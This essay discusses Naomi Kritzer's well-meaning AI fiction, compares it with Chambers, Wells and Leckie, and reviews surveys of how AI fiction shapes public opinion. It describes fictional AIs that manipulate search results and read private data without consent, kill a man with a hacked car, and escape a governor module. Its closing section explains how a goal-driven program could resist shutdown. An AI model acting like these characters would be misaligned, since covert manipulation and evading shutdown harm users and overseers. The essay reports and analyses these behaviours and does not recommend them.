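# Naomi Kritzer and the well-meaning AI in science fiction

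## Kritzer's stories of an AI that wants to help

Naomi Kritzer is an American writer of science fiction and fantasy who lives in St. Paul, Minnesota. She has published short stories since 1999, as well as two linked fantasy novels, a fantasy trilogy and several later novels. She has won four Hugo Awards, which members of the World Science Fiction Convention vote on each year. Two were for "Cat Pictures Please" (2015) and "Better Living Through Algorithms" (2023), each about an artificial intelligence that tries to make people's lives better. Between those stories she wrote two novels for teenagers, *Catfishing on CatNet* (2019) and *Chaos on CatNet* (2021), which grew out of "Cat Pictures Please."

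Reviewers often contrast these works with the AI takeover story, in which machines turn on humanity. The usual example is *The Terminator* (1984), where a defence computer called Skynet starts a nuclear war and then sends machines to kill the survivors. Kritzer's main AI characters are benevolent AIs, fictional AIs that want people to do well and act on that wish, whether or not they succeed.

That definition covers only motive, so a well-meaning AI can still do damage. It can also do some good without ever asking the people concerned. This is paternalism, which means acting for someone's good without their consent because one thinks one knows better. Kritzer's first AI is a paternalist from the start, and most of the story's comedy and unease come from its paternalism.

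### "Cat Pictures Please"

The story appeared in January 2015 in the hundredth issue of the online magazine *Clarkesworld*. Its narrator is an AI that accidentally became conscious inside a search engine. In *The AI Computer as Therapist*, the literary scholar Kevin Spicer quotes its account of its origins: a team of programmers built it in the labs of a large corporation in Mountain View, California, and none of them knows it is conscious. It knew at once that it wanted cat pictures, but it did not know what its purpose was. It explains that an AI doesn't need consciousness to run a search engine or guess what a user meant to type, but does need it to work out what the user actually needs, which it considers the interesting problem.

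The AI looks for a moral code. It tries the Ten Commandments, the Buddhist Eightfold Path and Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics (the rules built into his fictional robots), but finds them of limited use, mostly because their authors had beings with bodies in mind. It has also read about Hal, Skynet and the Matrix, and does not want to be like them. It settles on another work of fiction as its model, Bruce Sterling's "Maneki Neko". In a joke that also foreshadows the plot, it says it likes the story "because all the people in it do what the AI tells them to do".

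The narrator works with what it knows about people: where they live, work and shop, and what they look up in private. David Steffen writes in *Hugo Short Story Review* that the AI moves some search results ahead of others so that a person sees the nudge they need, and that nobody can detect the change.

The AI tries to help three people. One of them, Stacy, has untreated depression, a job she hates and a roommate who never washes the dishes. The AI wants her to see a therapist and find other work, and eventually she does both.

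Bob is the pastor of a very conservative church who preaches against same-sex marriage and looks for sex with men on Craigslist. The AI has read the research and concluded that gay men stay gay and are much happier out, so it steers Bob towards men who might know him, to force him to come out. One of them does recognise him, but keeps his secret and talks him into telling his wife. When the AI last reports on him, Bob has moved to Iowa with his cat, works at a liberal Methodist church and is dating a Lutheran. The AI had planned to expose Bob, and his story ends happily because the man who recognised him treated him with more care than the AI had.

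Bethany also seems to be depressed. She leaves her bills unpaid, raises money from strangers online and spends it on expensive shoes that hurt her feet. Jessica King, in *Kindness Constructed in Technology*, quotes the AI's exasperated wish that Bethany would "let me run her life for a week", but Bethany doesn't know that anyone is offering.

Towards the end, the AI decides that its meddling has been too unreliable and starts running a dating service. The fan wiki TV Tropes notes that the fee is cat pictures. The service has a clear advantage over doctored search results because people know they are using it. But Spicer points out that the AI still looks through everyone's social media and bank accounts, and that the lack of permission does not bother it.

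The story won the Hugo and Locus awards for best short story and was a finalist for the Nebula, and most reviewers found it charming. Skiffy and Fanty's *Short and Sublime* called it optimistic science fiction about people "too hapless to help themselves". Dreaming About Other Worlds' *Clarkesworld* (2015) found the humour in the AI's bafflement when its "human pets" ignore or fail to notice its perfectly reasonable suggestions. Clancy Weeks, in *Clarkesworld #100, January 2015*, called it the best evidence yet that nobody need fear the singularity, the hypothetical point at which machine intelligence escapes human control. Weeks was probably half joking. A short story isn't evidence about real machines, and this one's narrator has every reason to speak well of itself.

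Two early reviews were less enthusiastic. Lois Tilton, in *Locus Online*, called the story "amusing" and "lite" but drew attention to "how easily good intentions can backfire". That describes the scheme for Bob, but it fits the results less well. By the AI's own count, two of its three people end up better off and the third carries on as she was, so its good intentions mostly miss rather than backfire. Charlotte Ashley, in *Apex Magazine*, praised the AI's "warm, human voice" and its "fundamental sense of goodwill", but faulted Kritzer for making it "improbably US-centric" and for leaving the world's larger problems alone. The plot supports her criticism. The AI can see the whole world's searches, but it spends its attention on a bad job, a closeted pastor and a shoe habit. It mentions hunger as an example of how people fail to live by what they profess, since they say they believe in feeding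 the hungry and then write one cheque a year.

Steffen liked the story very much, but it made him uneasy. He observed that search results are never a neutral view of the web, and that whoever sets the ranking shapes what everyone else sees. Kritzer's AI happens to be kind, but a real company already holds the power it uses.

### The CatNet novels

The AI of the short story helps strangers who do not know it exists, but in *Catfishing on CatNet* it has friends. It goes by CheshireCat, uses the pronoun "they", and runs CatNet, a social network where people share cat pictures. CheshireCat sorts members into chat rooms, called Clowders, with people they are likely to get on with. For one member, sixteen-year-old Steph, CatNet is the only constant in her life, because her mother keeps moving her from town to town to hide from Steph's father, whom her mother describes as violent.

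CheshireCat can see as much as the earlier AI could. Green Man Review's *Naomi Kritzer’s Catfishing on CatNet* lists browser histories, email and networked security systems, but says CheshireCat is lonely because they are in every Clowder and can't tell anyone who they are. That loneliness draws them to Steph. Unlike the search engine, which wanted people to take its advice, CheshireCat wants company and so somewhat needs the people they help. Steph and the AI take turns narrating, and when outsiders discover CheshireCat, Steph and the others have to rescue the AI.

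In her Fantasy Literature review of *Catfishing on CatNet*, Tadiana Jones complained that the AI never quite felt like one to her because it was so chatty and thought so much like a human. She decided that this was the point, since Kritzer treats a self-aware AI as a person like any other, with the same claim to acceptance and respect. Jones also noted the character's odd mixture of surveillance, skilled hacking and naive eagerness to help.

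The mixture becomes dangerous in this book. When Steph complains about a horrible English teacher, CheshireCat searches the teacher's internet history. Ellen Cheeseman-Meyer (2019), in *The Internet Is Watching You, and It Really Wants to Help*, describes a scene in which CheshireCat spies on Steph's father, Michael, through devices in his house, realises from the sounds that he is beating his partner, and can do nothing to stop it. According to TV Tropes, CheshireCat's creator, Annette, has installed a failsafe that cuts the AI off from the internet if they do anything harmful, and CheshireCat later hacks a self-driving car and runs Michael down with it.

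Cheeseman-Meyer found the shutdown terrifying, and the novel puts the reader on CheshireCat's side. From Annette's position, though, the failsafe worked as intended, because an AI had just used a car as a weapon out of loyalty to a friend. This is the clearest example in these stories of an AI with good motives acting unsafely. Cheeseman-Meyer still found the book comforting and compared it to a weighted blanket, but one blogger's *Book Review* (2021) called CheshireCat's behaviour "disturbing in its implications", given how much information about everybody is on the internet. The novel won the Lodestar Award for young adult fiction and an Edgar Award, the American prize for mystery writing.

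*Chaos on CatNet* introduces a second, far less scrupulous AI. According to the publisher, Tor Teen, a mysterious entity breaks into social networks and chat rooms to stir up paranoia and real-world violence, and Steph and her new friend Nell try to stop it with CheshireCat's help. The slogan is "It takes an AI to catch an AI". Kirkus Reviews adds that Nell comes from a cult that predicts the end of the world, and that a fellow student draws both girls into an app-based game that gives each player personalised tasks. CheshireCat also nudges people using what it knows about them. In the sequel, a Lodestar finalist, Kritzer shows what this method can do without goodwill, and so concedes part of Steffen's worry.

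### "Better Living Through Algorithms"

Two years later, Kritzer wrote about another app that hands out personalised tasks, this time a well-meaning one. *Better Living Through Algorithms* (Kritzer, 2023) replaces the talkative AI narrator with Linnea, who has a dull office job. The AI reaches her only through pop-up messages and telephone calls from other users.

The app is called Abelique. Linnea's friend June loves it, and her friend Margo thinks it is a cult. Linnea installs it because her boss, Keith, pressures her to, believing it will make his staff productive. When she fills in the opening questionnaire with the goals Keith would like, the app deletes her answers, tells her that her use is private and for her own benefit, and offers to produce a report for Keith that will make her look obedient. She admits she used to want to draw.

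From then on Abelique makes many small decisions for her. It plans her meals within her usual budget, gets her onto the bus, keeps her off Twitter and tells her to draw a dragon, even a bad one. People do much of the work. Volunteers call each other to say good morning or to pass on a reminder about the dentist, and when the app picks outfits from a video of a user's closet, it turns out that other members with an eye for clothes are choosing them. The app also collects small sums by rounding up purchases, and it covers the bills of some users who have quit their jobs, at least one of whom quit because the app told them to.

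It works, and Linnea is happier. Then managers notice that the app is sending people home on time, and within days a "security bulletin" urges everyone to delete it. Linnea concedes that the bulletin's complaint about privacy is sound, but she doubts that Keith is worried about her privacy. Newspapers call the people behind the app "shadowy", and new sign-ups nearly stop. Users fear that the app will close, and it begins steering them to meet in parks and coffee shops so that they can keep in touch.

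Then Margo tracks down the makers, a laboratory at Temple University in Philadelphia that built an AI, gave it the goal of making people happy, and watched what happened. Her articles bring renewed interest, and Abelique doesn't close. Instead it gets worse as people join to push pyramid schemes and meal-replacement shakes, and one morning Linnea's wake-up call is a recorded advertisement. She drifts away and stops drawing. Months later another former user texts to ask whether she would like to paint. Linnea asks if the app is behind the invitation, and it isn't. They go to the park, find others sketching there, and Linnea lends a brush to a woman who worries that she isn't a member.

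The story won the 2024 Hugo for best short story and was a Nebula finalist. Broken Engines' *A positive (maybe?) take on AI?* (2024), written by a reviewer tired of Frankenstein's monster, HAL 9000 and the Terminator, welcomed it as an original picture of AI going right. The review gave it only three stars, however, and called it barely science fiction, since an optimist could imagine it happening now. The "maybe" in the title is apt because Abelique is a borderline case of a benevolent AI. It pursues people's happiness because a laboratory set it that goal, and Kritzer gives no sign of whether it has a mind that could want this. Nothing suggests that Abelique minds when Linnea stops writing, whereas CheshireCat would be hurt if Steph stopped.

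### Help that nobody asked for

Spicer makes the most developed case against the AI of "Cat Pictures Please". He draws on the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan, who warned analysts against wanting a patient's good too much. In Lacan's account, people are divided about what they want and often cling to habits that make them miserable, so a helper who already has the answer cuts short their effort to find out. Spicer thinks Kritzer's AI resembles a bad therapist because it is sure it knows how everyone ought to live. He allows that it may suspect it is a bad therapist, since it keeps trying to send people to real ones.

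King approaches the same problem by looking at the people in the story. She reads it as a fantasy of rescue by a machine that never terrorises or manipulates anyone. The fantasy, in her view, depends on portraying human beings as helpless without the machine. She seems right about how the story portrays people, but she is too generous to the machine, because secretly rearranging what Bob sees so that he will meet someone who recognises him is manipulation, however kindly meant.

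The objection is persuasive even if one doesn't accept Lacan. Bob stood to lose his marriage and his livelihood, and he never agreed to the risk. Stacy had no chance to refuse the AI's help. That objection remains even though she is better off and the AI had a reason to keep quiet, since asking her would have revealed its existence and somebody might then have switched it off.

Kritzer's later AIs leave people more room to argue or refuse. Steph learns who CheshireCat is and can argue with them, although her English teacher and her father get no such chance. Abelique's users install the app themselves and click through its permissions, but Linnea does so under pressure from her boss and without much thought, and no one tells her that she is part of an experiment. Margo's articles rather gloss over the ethics of this. A former graduate student on the project defends it by saying that the researchers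 only ever compared one good thing with another and never tried to make anybody unhappy, but this is a defence of their motives and doesn't address consent. Linnea can still ignore the wake-up calls, and when she does, the app asks less of her.

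## How her AI compares with those of Chambers, Wells and others

The AI characters of Naomi Kritzer, Becky Chambers and Martha Wells are often all called "friendly AI," but they want very different things. Kritzer's AIs set out to improve other people's lives. Readers also tend to like the machines of Chambers and Wells, two American writers. These machines can be kind, but they have their own plans, and unwanted help is rarely the problem with them. Chambers's AIs look for a life of their own, and Wells's Murderbot mostly wants to be left alone with its television serials.

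### Machines with plans of their own

Chambers's Sidra starts out as Lovelace, the AI that runs a spaceship in *The Long Way to a Small, Angry Planet* (2014). Late in that book, a reboot erases the Lovelace the crew knew, and the new mind that replaces her leaves the ship in a synthetic human body. In *A Closed and Common Orbit* (2016), she takes the name Sidra and tries to make friends, although the law forbids AIs to use such bodies and anyone she meets might turn her in.

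Chambers's Sidra doesn't much like having a body. *10 Thought-Provoking Novels About Artificial Intelligence* quotes a 2016 interview in which Chambers said that AIs in science fiction so often aspire to a physical form that she wanted to explore the other side. Lorna Wallace, in Reactor's *Five A.I. Characters I'd Be Proud to Call My Friend* (2024), describes Sidra as going from a whole spaceship to being "crammed into a human body". Kritzer's search engine can look into everyone's life at once, while Sidra can no longer see most of what she once could and has to hide from the people around her.

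In Chambers's two Monk and Robot novellas (2021 and 2022), robots worked in factories until they became conscious and left for the wilderness, and people let them go. Audible's essay *The robots are taking over* calls this perhaps the cosiest picture of humans and robots living together, since the robots could have taken revenge for their years of labour. Generations later, a robot named Mosscap comes back to find out what people need. Kritzer's first AI also tries to find this out, but it searches people's private data, whereas Mosscap asks them.

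Murderbot is a harder case. It is a SecUnit, a security guard made of machine parts and human tissue, which a company rents out to clients. A governor module punishes any disobedience with pain or death, but Murderbot has secretly hacked it before the first novella, *All Systems Red* (2017), begins. In her *New Scientist* essay, *Sci-fi author Martha Wells, author of the Murderbot series*, Wells explains that Murderbot has never made a decision for itself and is overwhelmed by its choices, so it searches its world's version of the internet and finds serials to watch. On its contracts at mining colonies, it has only seen people who were frightened, trapped or hurting each other. The serials comfort it and teach it how people behave the rest of the time.

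Murderbot chose its name because it had once killed the miners it was guarding, and it still kills attackers when it has to. But it goes to great lengths to protect people it cares about, while insisting that they are only clients. KBIA's *'Murderbot' Is Not Your Typical AI* (2021) contrasts evil AIs such as HAL with good ones such as Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, and puts Murderbot in neither group. Murderbot's friend ART, a spaceship's mind designed to work in a team with humans, is a closer match for CheshireCat. Wells told Scientific American, in *We're Light-Years Away from True Artificial Intelligence, Says Murderbot Author Martha Wells*, that one of the best descriptions of ART she had seen was Skynet as an academic with a family.

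Murderbot is the most direct answer to the fear of takeover, because Wells begins as an AI takeover story would, with an armed machine that has escaped human control. Everyone in its world would expect a massacre if they knew. The novelist Justin C. Key, in *Nine Memorable Depictions of AI in Fiction* (2026), mentions Skynet as the usual version of this fear and notes that Murderbot would rather binge on television than conquer humanity. So a free machine need not be murderous, although we can't predict from one SecUnit how another would act.

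Chambers deals with the fear by changing who is in danger. Sidra has more to fear from people than they have from her, and the factory robots leave. The blogger James Wallace Harris (2025), in *A Psalm for the Wild-Built and A Prayer for the Crown-Shy*, found the novellas pleasant to read but thought such hopeful subgenres, though appealing, were "ultimately not realistic".

Of these writers' AIs, Kritzer's seem the least reassuring, even though they are the most eager to help. They have much of what makes Skynet frightening, including access to nearly everything on the network, and CheshireCat has used a car to run a man down. People have no protection from these AIs except the AIs' good intentions.

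### Takeover as a slave revolt

Wells doesn't think of Murderbot as a reassuring character. In her 2024 Jack Williamson Lecture at Eastern New Mexico University, quoted in Grossberg's *Achieving personhood, escaping slavery and defending bodily autonomy*, she said it was "very weird" that many people took *All Systems Red* for a cute robot story. She thought she had written about slavery, bodily autonomy and personhood, the standing of a being whose own interests and choices count morally. One reviewer, writing about a book in which another character is an enslaved sexbot, wondered why Murderbot was so wary of humans when they were all so nice to it. According to the profile *Murderbot, She Wrote* (2024), when a woman at a reading praised the subtlety of the politics, Wells replied that she didn't think it was particularly subtle.

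Wells's argument starts with Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which gave English the word "robot". In the play, a company makes artificial workers to serve humans, and the workers revolt. In a passage that Liptak reproduces in *Machine revolt*, Wells says that Čapek opposed enslaving such beings, but that many later writers treated it as acceptable to create a conscious being whose only purpose is to serve. In their stories, the machine objects to serving, goes on a rampage and has to be destroyed.

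In her *New Scientist* essay, she explains why the owners in her books expect the rampage. They know at some level that they are treating conscious beings as disposable tools, and they assume the machines want vengeance because they would want it themselves. In the usual plot, the machine does go on a rampage, which serves as the excuse for having enslaved it. Murderbot is angry, and has reason to be, but it doesn't go on a rampage.

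Wells's lecture also quoted Ann Leckie, whose novel *Ancillary Justice* (2013) is narrated by the former AI of a warship. Leckie regards the AI takeover story as a slave revolt told from the owners' side, in which beings defending their lives, or wanting to be recognised as conscious, become all-powerful villains. She thinks it does harm outside fiction, because it trains people to see any oppressed group that seeks justice as a threat to everyone's existence. In her own trilogy, as *Resisting the Empire* (2021) describes it, a few conscious ships and a space station resist an empire that regards them as equipment, and try to protect others from it.

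Leckie and Wells's argument fits Skynet better than one might expect. In *Terminator 2* (1991), Skynet attacks after its operators panic and try to shut it down, so it is defending its life, although killing billions of people goes far beyond self-defence. The argument fits HAL less well. Cole Rush, in *Five Memorably Unique Takes on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), attributes HAL's murders to a conflict between its mission and the questions its crew keep asking. A machine with badly chosen or contradictory instructions could be dangerous without resenting anyone, and freeing it would not help. Leckie and Wells have a strong case about what many of these stories assume about servants and masters, but it covers only one of the reasons to fear a powerful machine.

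It is also a case for AI personhood, and it does not support the idea that a good AI is a helpful one. If the original wrong was to make a conscious being solely to serve, then a machine that serves cheerfully is still a victim of it. Everything Is Horrible's 2020 essay *Revolt Against the Robot Revolution* makes this point about the well-behaved robots of older fiction. In its account, the robot nursemaid of Isaac Asimov's "Robbie" (1940) echoes the loyal Black "Mammy" figure that *Gone with the Wind* had just made popular again, and Arnold Schwarzenegger's reformed Terminator is another servant who gives his life for his human master. Wells says Murderbot decides to "half-ass its job", and by this standard that is part of what makes it admirable.

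The slave-revolt argument, which is about what people owe to machines, only partly fits Kritzer's AI. The narrator of "Cat Pictures Please" does work for a corporation without pay, and it hides because its makers might switch it off. But nobody ordered it to improve Stacy's life. It went looking for a purpose, chose this one and later set its own fee, so it isn't a happy servant in the sense of the "Robbie" comparison. Because it can rearrange Bob's and Bethany's lives and they can't do anything to it, the main worry about this AI is what it owes to people.

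The argument fits CheshireCat better. Annette's failsafe resembles a governor module, though it responds to harm rather than disobedience, and when it cuts CheshireCat off, the AI's friends treat this as something done to a person. In *The Internet Is Watching You, and It Really Wants to Help*, Cheeseman-Meyer credits "creativity and solidarity" with saving both Steph and the AI, so the help goes both ways. Recognising CheshireCat as a person doesn't excuse them for running Michael down with a car, since a human friend would have to answer for the same act. Abelique may have no mind at all, in which case there is nobody to free.

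*Revolt Against the Robot Revolution* is mainly a review of Benjanun Sriduangkaew's novel *Machine's Last Testament* (2020), which offers a useful comparison with Kritzer's AI. The novel's AI, Samsara, regulates every part of life on its world to maximise the happiness of citizens, while refugees who want to become citizens wait in camps and populations beyond its borders face conquest. Samsara is neither a slave nor a rebel, and its aim is much like Abelique's, but it has an army and counts only citizens' happiness.

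### Kritzer and Wells in conversation

Kritzer and Wells discussed some of these problems in February 2020, three months after *Catfishing on CatNet* came out, in a conversation with the novelists Fran Wilde, Malka Older, Curtis C. Chen and Max Gladstone. Tor.com, the online magazine now called Reactor, published it as *Artificial Intelligence in Fiction, Fact, and Our Dreams for the Future* (2020).

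Kritzer brought up paternalism. She asked the others about "those times when a computer decides it knows better than you what you need", and wondered what this would be like with an AI that thought, "maybe even correctly", that it was smarter than people and better informed about their needs. She presented this as a problem even though she allowed that the AI might be right, which is the best defence of her own fictional AI. Wells was more worried about incompetence. She said that telephone systems that can't understand a caller's accent are frustrating enough, and that it would be much worse if they made decisions from a flawed idea of what the caller needs. Chen was happy to take directions from a map app but wanted a manual override. Gladstone asked how often it is really the computer that knows what you need, and how often it is "the business development office".

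Gladstone's question is worth asking about "Cat Pictures Please", where the company that owns the search engine doesn't know what its machine is doing and so never interferes. Kritzer seemed ambivalent about commercial tracking. Her phone had tracked her weekly grocery trips, always on the same day, to a plaza with a liquor store, but it had never offered her a coupon for that store. She said a coupon would be "creepy but useful instead of just creepy".

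Kritzer wasn't complacent about real machines, though her fiction may be comforting. Wells raised the problem of algorithmic bias, giving the example of an AI that absorbs the racism and misogyny of the users it is supposed to moderate, and asked whether anyone knew of a remedy. Kritzer thought there were ways to counter the problem but that people first had to admit it existed. She had seen people online, mostly white, deny it completely because they believed an algorithm must be free of human prejudice. When Chen asked about the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, Kritzer called a treaty against fully autonomous weapons a "self-evidently good idea" and compared it to the ban on biological weapons.

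Wells said she disliked stories in which an AI wants to be human, because it would lose so much by having its consciousness "squished down into a human body". She preferred *Ancillary Justice*, whose narrator loses her ship and all her other bodies through no choice of her own. Chambers's Sidra is unhappy in her new body for much the same reason. Kritzer replied to Wells with an example of the reverse, the characters in Ada Palmer's Terra Ignota novels who grow up as human computers and defend their way of life. Kritzer's own AIs also fit Wells's preference. CheshireCat wants friends and shows no great wish for a body.

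### Who puts these authors together

It is hard to find a critic who discusses Kritzer, Chambers and Wells together, though Chambers and Wells are often paired. The Vermont newspaper Seven Days names both as popular examples of "cozy science fiction" in its review of *Sunward*, William Alexander's novel about a courier who fosters young robots. It uses the term for smaller stories with lower stakes and some sweetness and humour. The Audible essay also mentions both, along with Leckie, but not Kritzer.

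The recommendation lists show a similar pattern. Wallace's list of five AI friends includes Sidra and Murderbot, and a reader, L. E. Dee, added CheshireCat in the comments as an all-time favourite. Rush's list includes Sidra and HAL. Readers suggested adding Murderbot and the CatNet books, and one described CheshireCat as a "benevolent, if occasionally stumbling, AI". Key's list includes Murderbot but nothing by Chambers or Kritzer.

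Janelle Shane, who writes about the odd behaviour of real machine-learning systems, also chose Murderbot but neither of the others in *9 New Books That Show How Truly Weird Artificial Intelligence Can Be*. The omission of CatNet probably means little, because Shane was recommending fiction from the two years she spent on her own book. That book came out in the same month as *Catfishing on CatNet*, and "Cat Pictures Please" was already too old to qualify.

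Critics who do compare Kritzer's AI with another character tend not to choose Murderbot. *Love in the Time of Science Fiction* (2018) pairs the narrator of "Cat Pictures Please" with Samantha, the operating system a man falls in love with in the film *Her* (2013), and finds the two equally benevolent. King pairs the story with Annalee Newitz's "When Robot and Crow Saved East St. Louis" (2018) and reads both as signs of a growing expectation that technology will serve humanity wholeheartedly. Both comparisons are about helpfulness or affection, which may be why neither involves Murderbot.

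### Kind machines before Kritzer

Any shift towards kinder AI in science fiction had precedents. Asimov was writing about loyal robots in 1940. In his story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), Machines manage the world economy and quietly push their opponents out of influential jobs for humanity's good, a far larger-scale paternalism than anything in "Cat Pictures Please". His robot detective R. Daneel Olivaw later takes on a duty to humanity as a whole and secretly guides its history for thousands of years. Mike, the computer in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), is lonely, loves jokes and helps a lunar colony win its independence. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, which began in 1987, enormously intelligent Minds look after a society where people want for nothing.

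Other fictional AIs are closer to Kritzer's. The narrator of "Cat Pictures Please" openly takes Sterling's "Maneki Neko" (1998) as a model. In Sterling's story, a network gets strangers to do each other small favours. Cat Eldridge, the publisher of Green Man Review, calls Kritzer's story "a unique take" in *Naomi Kritzer's Cat Pictures Please and Other Stories*, which discusses her 2017 collection. When an interviewer for Lightspeed's *Author Spotlight* suggested that Sterling's benign network was original even in 2011, Sterling said that unique ideas were overrated and that the internet's gift economy was an obvious one. Robert J. Sawyer's trilogy about Webmind (2009 to 2011) has a mind that emerges on the web and befriends a teenage girl. There is even a partial precedent for the cats in Turing Hopper, the AI detective in Donna Andrews's mysteries of the early 2000s, whom one reader who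 commented on Rush's list remembered as the reason there are so many cute cat videos online.

Writers have also kept writing about dangerous machines. Two years after "Cat Pictures Please", the Los Angeles Times (2017) surveyed four new robot novels and found that malevolent AIs bent on destroying humanity were a common theme. One of the four was C. Robert Cargill's *Sea of Rust*, set after humans have lost a war with their robots. The hero of Cargill's prequel, *Day Zero* (2021), is a robot nanny shaped like a stuffed tiger who protects a boy while other robots are killing people. In Seattle Public Library's November column *5 fiction and nonfiction books that dive into AI* (2025), the librarians Misha Stone and Anne Cisney recommended both Newitz's cosy novella about robots running a noodle restaurant and a bleak satire by Adrian Tchaikovsky.

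Counting would be a better test than examples, but nobody seems to have counted kind and hostile AIs in novels and short stories across the decades. The designer Christopher Noessel listed more than a hundred films and television series about AI for Sci-fi Interfaces' *What AI Stories Aren't We Telling (That We Should Be)?* and found that the number per year rose sharply after 2010. That count includes AI of every kind and leaves out books, for which Kritzer, Chambers and Wells are best known. Long franchises such as *The Terminator* also weigh heavily in it, as Noessel acknowledges. Wright (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, summarises a study by Hirotaka Osawa and colleagues that sorts fictional AIs into four types: machine, human, buddy and infrastructure. The human type, usually a metaphor for people, was the most common. The study bases these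 types on traits such as bodies, language and learning, not on goodwill, and doesn't track them over time.

There is somewhat better evidence that writers in the 2010s became more interested in the machine's own point of view. In *Robot Bechdel Test*, an episode of the engineering podcast Embedded, Wells said she had been reading a lot of fiction about robots and machine intelligences because so much of it seemed to be coming out, and she mentioned *Ancillary Justice*. By 2018, *5 Books That Give Voice to Artificial Intelligence* (Roberts and Rafael 2018) could recommend a list of books on that basis, and it added Vina Jie-Min Prasad's "Fandom for Robots" as an extra. The hero of Prasad's story is an old robot who starts writing fan fiction because human fans handle the robot character in a television show so badly.

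## What hopeful AI stories are said to do for public thinking

Nobody seems to have studied how Kritzer's stories affect their readers' opinions of AI. A common argument for hopeful AI fiction in general is that fiction shapes what people think of AI, hostile machines dominate that fiction, this misleads people, and stories of well-meaning AI would correct the mistake. Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* makes most of this case through interviews with researchers and campaigners, though it doesn't mention Kritzer.

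### Fiction and opinion

The magazine reports that entertainment "strongly shapes people's perceptions of AI" and credits the finding to researchers at the University of Texas at Austin. The study is almost certainly *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022), and its findings are weaker than the magazine's claim.

In the spring of 2020, Nader and colleagues surveyed 1,222 people in the United States, using quotas to match the census on age, education and gender. The questions covered films, television and video games, but not books. People who said they learned about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to believe that AI could take over the world. That belief was more closely tied to whether they thought entertainment portrays AI realistically. The percentages below are calculated from the survey's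 counts and leave out people with no opinion.

| Belief about real AI | Find AI in entertainment realistic | Find it unrealistic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I could feel affection for an AI | 42% | 15% |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% |
| AI could take over the world | 24% | 19% |
| AI could replace human jobs | 54% | 69% |
| AI could run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% |

The gap on takeover is small, and people who find the films realistic are also more hopeful. These are correlations from a single survey. Films may have given people their beliefs, but someone who already expected a takeover would also find *The Terminator* more believable. Nader and colleagues concluded that entertainment is "not as big of an influence" as one might suspect.

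No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have given people published fiction about AI and measured the effect, which could separate cause from correlation. *How multimodal narrative and visual representations of human-like service robots shape attitudes* comes nearest, using videos and short written scenes. Afterwards, people's negative attitudes to robots had fallen by 0.41 standard deviations, a moderate change, and their sense of connection with the robots had risen by 0.84, a large one. So a sympathetic depiction can shift attitudes, at least in an experiment designed for that purpose. ASU News' *Friend or foe?* describes related work by Pat Pataranutaporn, Ruby Liu, Ed Finn and Pattie Maes, who found that people's prior beliefs about an AI system change their experience of using it. However, being told something about a system just before using it is quite different from having seen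 a film like *The Terminator* years ago.

Interviews give a better idea of what people do with the films they remember. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT appeared and half after. None studied science or engineering. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected.

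Fifty of the 60 students brought up science fiction unprompted. When describing a bad future, they readily named uprisings and machine dictatorships, and one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were mostly short and vague, with better healthcare or robots that did the dishes. Yet most students thought the films greatly exaggerated, and only two found them highly realistic. The second group also relied less on films, because many of them had used ChatGPT or similar tools. Vicsek and Pinter call the difference an "imagination gap": these students had detailed pictures of disaster from fiction but were not convinced that it would happen.

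The sample is small and unrepresentative, but the result fits *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a review of research published up to 2025, which found that science fiction's effect on society depends heavily on context and isn't linear. Sometimes the effect is easy to see. When the New York police acquired a robot dog from Boston Dynamics in 2020, it reminded many residents of the killer robot dogs in an episode of *Black Mirror*, and City Council members mentioned the resemblance when they denounced the purchase. The contract ended in April 2021. According to Nader and colleagues, the episode gave opponents a vivid comparison, though they may have objected to a police robot anyway.

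### How far hostile machines dominate

The second premise is more plausible for famous films than for science fiction as a whole, which has included kind machines since at least Asimov's time. Even for films, people's impressions vary. One of the Budapest students estimated that four out of five robot films are about robots taking control. But when the Texas survey asked people to choose from a list of images of AI in entertainment, with more than one choice allowed, 647 chose helpful robots and 527 chose killer robots.

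Even if hostile machines dominate AI fiction, they haven't made most Americans pessimistic about AI. In the Texas survey, 49% were optimistic about its future and 20% were pessimistic. Similarly, Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that most people in an online study held optimistic views and disagreed with extreme negative ones. Hopeful stories may therefore have fewer frightened people to reassure than their supporters assume.

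### The trouble with the Terminator

The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI and other technologies. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures program, told Scientific American that when the institute first began warning about AI, all the press coverage of its work "had a Terminator in it". She said that people asked to imagine a powerful AI tend to think of a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", but that real systems have no malevolence.

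Many AI safety researchers agree that *The Terminator* misleads by showing a machine that wants to destroy people. They still worry about AI, but more about a capable system that pursues a badly specified goal and has no feelings about people either way.

Disney's *Fantasia* (1940) is closer to what they have in mind. Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water, and the broom floods the room. Suppose the broom ran a computer program that chose whichever action made a full cauldron most likely. Once the cauldron looked full, the program might put the probability at 99.9%, but another bucket would raise it slightly, since the cauldron might leak. The flood wouldn't count against this plan, because Mickey said nothing about the floor. Stopping the broom would lower the chance of a full cauldron, so a sufficiently clever program would look for ways to prevent Mickey from doing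 it, without resenting him or rebelling against its instructions.

Adding the floor to the instructions would fix only that mistake, and people care about too many things to list easily. Developers can instead train a system to learn what people want, but it may learn a goal that only resembles the intended one. Researchers often compare this with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who use birth control. Having kind developers isn't enough to solve these problems. Alignment, which is meant to solve them, is the work of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what people intend or what is good for them.

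Someone who rejects the Terminator as silly therefore still has this danger to consider. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute itself called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, and warned that people might lose control of their civilisation. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may ignore real concerns about AI because those concerns sound like the plot of a film.

The AI of "Cat Pictures Please" avoids malice only by luck. It became conscious by accident, and nobody gave it good aims. It searched for a moral code because it already wanted to behave well. Another accident might have produced a mind that wanted something else, and intelligence alone wouldn't have made it kind. Safety researchers say that people can't rely on this sort of luck.

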